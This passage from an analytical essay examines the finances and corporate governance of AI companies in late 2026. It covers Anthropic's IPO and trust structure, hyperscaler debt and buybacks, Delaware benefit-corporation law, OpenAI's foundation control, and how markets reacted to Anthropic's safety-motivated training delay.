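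Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told BNN Bloomberg that at this valuation "the growth plan is largely priced in." If so, Anthropic could meet its plan and still give new shareholders only an ordinary return. Investors will learn more from its first quarterly results as a listed company than from its first two days of trading, because they will then have to compare research spending with sales.

### The sell-off in November and December

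Anthropic went public in a falling market. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, less than 1% below its November 5 close (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*).

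Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed three worries behind the November 5 fall. Investors doubted the returns on AI spending, worried about how companies would finance it, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. These should affect different companies:

| Worry | Effect on a valuation | Companies that should lose most |
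|---|---|---|
| Poor returns | Less cash in future years | Owners of new data centers, and labs |
| Expensive financing | Higher discount rate, or more new shares | Companies that borrow heavily |
| Political limits on building | Later or smaller growth | Chipmakers and builders |

The fall in both hyperscaler and chip shares fits better with a belief that AI will earn less than expected, or with investors demanding a higher return on anything connected to it, than with concern about hyperscalers wasting money. If investors believed that the hyperscalers would keep wasting money, hyperscaler shares should fall, but chipmakers would still get their orders. Chip shares should fall if investors expected the waste to stop soon, but the hyperscalers would then at least save cash.

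Judging by the cloud companies' results, the returns are not obviously bad. Amazon's cloud business made $6.4 billion more operating profit in the third quarter than a year earlier, or about $26 billion more at a yearly rate. That is 12% of the roughly $211 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment over the past twelve months. Google Cloud's operating profits, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), imply a yearly increase of about $30 billion, or 15% of Alphabet's highest forecast for 2026 spending.

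These crude measures understate the return because many of the new data centers have not opened and some of the spending was for other businesses. They may also overstate it because the profits depend on how long chips last and AI labs pay part of their cloud bills with investors' money. The worry about returns is therefore mostly about what happens if the labs can't keep paying.

Financing worries also began before November. By late July 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen 36% for the year, its free cash flow was negative, and it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. Higher interest rates probably did not trigger the wider sell-off, because the Nasdaq reached a record in October even after government bond yields rose in September.

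Politics is the hardest of the three to assess. The big fall came two days after the election, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta shares had already dropped in October. Limits on new data centers could help companies that already own them, because scarce capacity rents for more, but would hurt labs that still need to rent. Most of the decline happened before Anthropic delayed its next big training run on November 30, so that decision can't explain it.

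### How the hyperscalers fund the gap

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centers and still have plenty left for shareholders. They returned much of this money through buybacks. Ehsan added up the cash flows of the four hyperscalers and Oracle for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
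| Buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| **Left after payments to shareholders** | **$27.8 billion** | **−$64.6 billion** |

Buybacks fell by 83%, while dividends rose slightly. Companies can stop buybacks with little notice, but they usually avoid cutting dividends because shareholders expect them every quarter. The companies spent 9.3% of their operating cash flow on buybacks and dividends combined, the lowest share in at least 15 years. Alphabet had not bought back any shares in 2026.

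The five companies borrowed much more than their $64.6 billion shortfall. They raised $326 billion of debt in 2026, about three times the 2025 total, according to S&P Global figures reported by Internetua. Some of this probably replaced old debt, and some will pay for next year's data centers. Free cash flow also leaves out other large costs, such as buying stakes in AI labs. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $41 billion from lenders and new shareholders, more than four times its free cash flow deficit. It expects to spend more in 2027, and Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in its latest filing, some running past 2031.

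On October 29, even Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017, although cash from its operations still covered its capital expenditure. The sale may be good planning, since a company can borrow more cheaply before it needs the money than after it runs short. It also suggests that Microsoft expects its cash surplus to shrink.

Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way, according to Business Standard. At Alphabet's value on October 30, $85 billion of new shares would be about 2.4% of the company. Ehsan warns that each existing share would get less of the same profit. But the company also gets cash for the new shares, so existing shareholders lose only if the company sells the shares too cheaply or invests the money badly.

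Share sales can also lower the price because investors take them as a sign that the shares are overpriced. Managers know more than investors and prefer to sell shares when they think the price is high. Asquith and Mullins (1986), in *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution*, found that industrial companies' shares fell about 3% on average when the companies announced a new issue. Some of Meta's fall in October could be this reaction rather than a judgment on its data centers.

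### Who bears the risk

Borrowing does not make a data center safer, but it can change who loses if the data center earns too little. Suppose a data center costs $100 and turns out to be worth either $160 or $60 a year later. A company can pay for it with its own cash or borrow $70. A hyperscaler can borrow at 5%, because lenders have a claim on its other profits too. A separate company that owns only the data center has to pay 10%:

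| | Owners, if worth $160 | Lenders, if worth $160 | Owners, if worth $60 | Lenders, if worth $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, no debt | +$60 | none | −$40 | none |
| Hyperscaler, $70 of debt at 5% | +$56.50 | +$3.50 | −$43.50 | +$3.50 |
| Separate company, $70 of debt at 10% | +$53 | +$7 | −$30 | −$10 |

In the bad outcome, the hyperscaler's shareholders bear the whole loss and still owe interest, while its lenders are repaid from advertising or software profits. In the separate company, the owners can lose only the $30 they put in, and the lenders lose $10. If the bad outcome has a 20% chance, the separate company's lenders earn about $3.60 on average, almost the same as the $3.50 from lending to the hyperscaler, but with much more risk.

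A hyperscaler's bondholders are fairly safe as long as its older businesses stay profitable. Alphabet's slowing search growth matters to lenders because AI could weaken the business whose profits support its AI debt. Lenders to Oracle face more risk, since the company spent $1.74 on capital expenditure for every dollar of operating cash in its fiscal year to May 2026. The risk is greater still for lenders to small companies that only rent out chips.

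Employees also bear some of the risk, because technology companies pay them partly in shares. If the share price falls, employees earn less unless the company issues them more shares. Buybacks used to offset most of the new shares issued to employees, and without buybacks existing shareholders' stakes shrink faster.

Xinhua reported that Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to pay for investments, acquisitions and staff while keeping its existing voting structure. Mark Zuckerberg would still control most of the votes, and the new shareholders may take on risk without getting a say in how the company spends the money. Investors who think Meta is building too many data centers can refuse to buy the new shares or offer less for them, but after buying, their only recourse is to sell.

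## Who can put other goals ahead of profit

Shareholders who dislike a company's spending plan can vote against its directors, sue them or sell their shares. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, voting and suing give outside shareholders little power, because founders, a trust or a foundation control the board. Whoever controls the board can pay for safety work that never earns a return, but can also keep funding a project that nobody else believes in.

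### Vote, sue or sell

Shareholders influence a research budget only indirectly. They elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, who draws up the budget. If nobody controls the votes, a small shareholder can gain influence by persuading the others. In 2013, Microsoft offered a board seat to ValueAct, an investment fund that owned less than 1% of its shares. At Meta, the same fund would have to persuade Mark Zuckerberg, who held about 61% of the votes in 2025.

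Lawsuits over spending rarely succeed at any company. Under the business judgment rule, US courts generally won't second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision. In 1916, Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that his company could build a giant plant and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. Michigan's highest court made Ford pay about $19 million in dividends in 1919, but it let him build the plant. Ford had hurt his own case by talking about helping the public instead of earning money for shareholders. Shareholders have a much weaker case against an executive who says that a project will eventually be profitable.

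Shareholders can always sell, but selling puts pressure on managers only through the share price. Suppose a company would be worth $100 under good managers and trades at $70 because it wastes money. A buyer could offer $85, stop the waste and gain $15. If the founder holds most of the votes, the buyer needs the founder's consent, and the waste can continue. A low share price also makes it more expensive to raise money, but this matters little to a company that already has plenty, such as Anthropic, which had about $232 billion after its public offering.

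### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not specify how much weight each should get.

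The same section protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Delaying a training run for six weeks would easily pass that test. Going ahead on schedule probably would too, so the law doesn't force directors to be cautious. Failing to strike the right balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says it does. Shareholders who won a case might therefore get a court order, but probably no money from the directors.

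Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of a private company's shares or, in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's public offering made such a case far easier to bring, but no easier to win. When private investors valued the company at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price on November 30, 2026, plaintiffs needed only about 18,800 shares, worth $2 million.

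A shareholder could sue the directors for giving safety too little weight or too much. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to other people merely because the company's public purpose would benefit them, so a victim of an AI accident would have to rely on other laws.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have less freedom to put the public first. In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that Meta's pursuit of profit harmed the other companies in its shareholders' portfolios. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. Meta can still spend heavily on safety, but its directors would need to connect the spending to Meta's own long-term value.

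### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A single share held by the founders normally decides the election of the other three directors and most other shareholder votes. If every public shareholder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%, or by more once they voted their ordinary shares.

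Although the trust has four board seats, the prospectus gives trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Vacancies weaken the trust further. In October, before the public offering, one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive could break a tie, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

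Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders lose their special share, and with it their control, after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in the company that holds it. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general votes, including those for three directors, while the trust would still choose most of the board. Even while the share exists, the public effectively decides if most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, because its votes then split the same way as the public's.

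The trust's share does not expire, but other parties may be able to overrule the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders do so, and the required majority grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees have a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. The trust is therefore most secure when the founders and employees disagree, or when both support it.

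The founders also bear only a small part of the cost of their decisions. Lichtenberg puts their ordinary shares at about 240 million each, or roughly 10% of the company in total. When Anthropic gives up $100 of value, the founders lose about $10. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, after which they would lose about $2 and still have the same votes. They therefore lose less money by choosing safety over profit, but also less by spending carelessly.

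### OpenAI and the founder-led companies

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, Stokel-Walker reports. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The restructuring terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. As written, this requirement puts safety further ahead of profit than Anthropic's duty to balance the two does.

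However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which should reduce this conflict. The attorneys general could also agree to change the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) in June said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

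Legal control of a company may not be enough for a board to put other goals ahead of profit. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later review found that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. But a board that tried to stop a profitable model could face the same pressure from employees who own shares.

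| Company | Who controls the board | What directors must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three | Shareholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| OpenAI | The foundation chooses all of them | The same, but only the mission on safety and security |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 | The company and its shareholders |
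| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in 2025 | The company and its shareholders |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with nearly 79% of the votes before the merger with xAI | The company and its shareholders |

Zuckerberg, Page and Brin hold shares with ten votes each, while ordinary buyers get one vote per share or none. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has allowed listed companies to require that shareholders hold a stake of up to 3% before suing on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $30 billion. Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, so their shareholders could replace the board if enough of them agreed.

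### When protection from shareholders helps

Protected managers can fund research that pays off too late for impatient investors, and can hold back a dangerous model without fear of losing their jobs. But nobody can stop them when they are wrong. Whether the protection is worth having depends on how good the managers' projects are and how well shareholders can tell good projects from bad.

Suppose a company can choose among projects that cost $100 each. A good one is worth $136 and a bad one $40. Protected managers fund them all, while shareholders who can veto projects judge each one correctly 75% of the time:

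| Share of projects that are good | Average profit, no veto | Average profit, shareholder veto |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7.20 | $14.40 |
| 83% | about $20 | about $20 |
| 90% | $26.40 | $22.80 |

Protection makes the shareholders richer only if more than five in six of the managers' projects are good. If shareholders were right only 60% of the time, perhaps because they could not see the experiments, that threshold would fall to just over 70%. The calculation includes only profit. If a project also reduced the risk of an accident that mostly harmed other people, shareholders might veto it even after judging its profit correctly.

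Meta shows how much a controlling founder can resist shareholders. Its shares fell about 64% in 2022. That October, Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capital expenditure and limit spending on the metaverse, Meta's name for its virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs over the following months, and its shares nearly tripled in 2023. So a falling share price can influence even a founder no one can outvote. But annual losses at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality products, grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024. Shareholders at another company might have stopped this spending, though Zuckerberg may still turn out to be right about the technology.

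Data on a larger group of companies look more favorable to founders. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. Three years is also short compared with the decades for which Anthropic's founders could keep control. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies with more than one class of shares start out more highly valued than similar companies but tend to lose that advantage as they age.

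### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment with human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

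*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. Yet Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

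One day's price isn't enough to conclude that investors reward caution. The delay should have had little direct effect on Anthropic's value. If all of the company's future cash arrived six weeks later, its value would fall by about 1.3% at a 12% discount rate, or about $16 billion. Its shares often move much more than that in a day. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that they fell by more than 10% at one point on their second day. They also rose 11% on the Friday before the announcement. If a typical daily move is 8%, a move of at least 7% would happen on more than a third of days, even without any news.

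Over the weekend, rumors also spread that Anthropic had used AI to break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise in the shares to those rumors. The actual papers only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two newer standards, and Anthropic saw no real-world risk to today's security, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, after investors knew this, so the false rumor may not explain the whole rise. But even the milder result could have improved investors' opinion of Anthropic's research.

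The rest of the market rose too, with the Nasdaq up 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Alphabet rose 7.4%, and several cybersecurity companies gained 8% to 12% (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). 정 mentions the view that the safety measures increased trust in Anthropic, but also thinks bargain hunters were buying after the shares fell below their $83 offering price the week before. About 336 million Anthropic shares changed hands that day, roughly 30% of the number sold in the public offering. Many of the buyers were probably trading on short-term news.

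Finally, investors already knew about at least one such delay. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was the same delay, the November 30 announcement added less than two weeks to the delay investors already knew about, which would lower the company's value by only about 0.4%. If it was an earlier delay, investors at least knew that Anthropic was willing to make such decisions.

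Investors could also like the delay for commercial reasons. A thief who stole the model could sell the same service without paying for the research, so better security protects future profits. Postponing the run may also free some chips for customers while Anthropic is paying extra for short-term compute. A delay that cost shareholders money and protected only other people would be a better test of whether Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit.

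### Telling caution from poor management

A safety delay and a badly run project can have the same effect on a company's accounts. Suppose a lab expects $10 billion of profit but earns $6 billion, and its executives blame safety work. If they had estimated beforehand that a delay would cost $1 billion, shareholders could ask what happened to the other $3 billion. But executives who first estimate the cost after the results are in can attribute the whole shortfall to safety.

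Shareholders can also look at results that the safety decision should not have affected. Postponing a new model might reduce sales, but it shouldn't raise the cost of serving customers with the old one or leave reserved chips idle. Anthropic, for example, attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to short-term compute and a donation charge, so it would be wrong to blame that loss on caution.

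Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on its goals, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts and how well it has done. But an AI model can lose its lead within months. Anthropic could publish a short record each quarter of every training run or release it delayed for safety, with the reason, the expected cost and the result that would allow work to resume. It has said it will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can't check that progress unless they know how much would be enough.

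The company should also report how many people and how much computing power it moved to safety work, and what that work achieved. Moving 100 engineers proves little if they spend the next six months on another product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions to slow down. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators could confirm that a safety problem was real and that the company worked on it, without publishing details that would help thieves or competitors.

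Evaluators still wouldn't know whether the managers had run the rest of the business well. Anthropic's trustees could ask both questions, since they choose most of the directors and don't gain from a higher share price. They could publish a yearly opinion on which safety decisions cost shareholders money and whether the company explained its results fairly. The trustees would be more credible if investors knew the terms they serve under. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement that may bind the trust was public. If shareholders can't outvote the founders, they at least need to know under what conditions the trust could.
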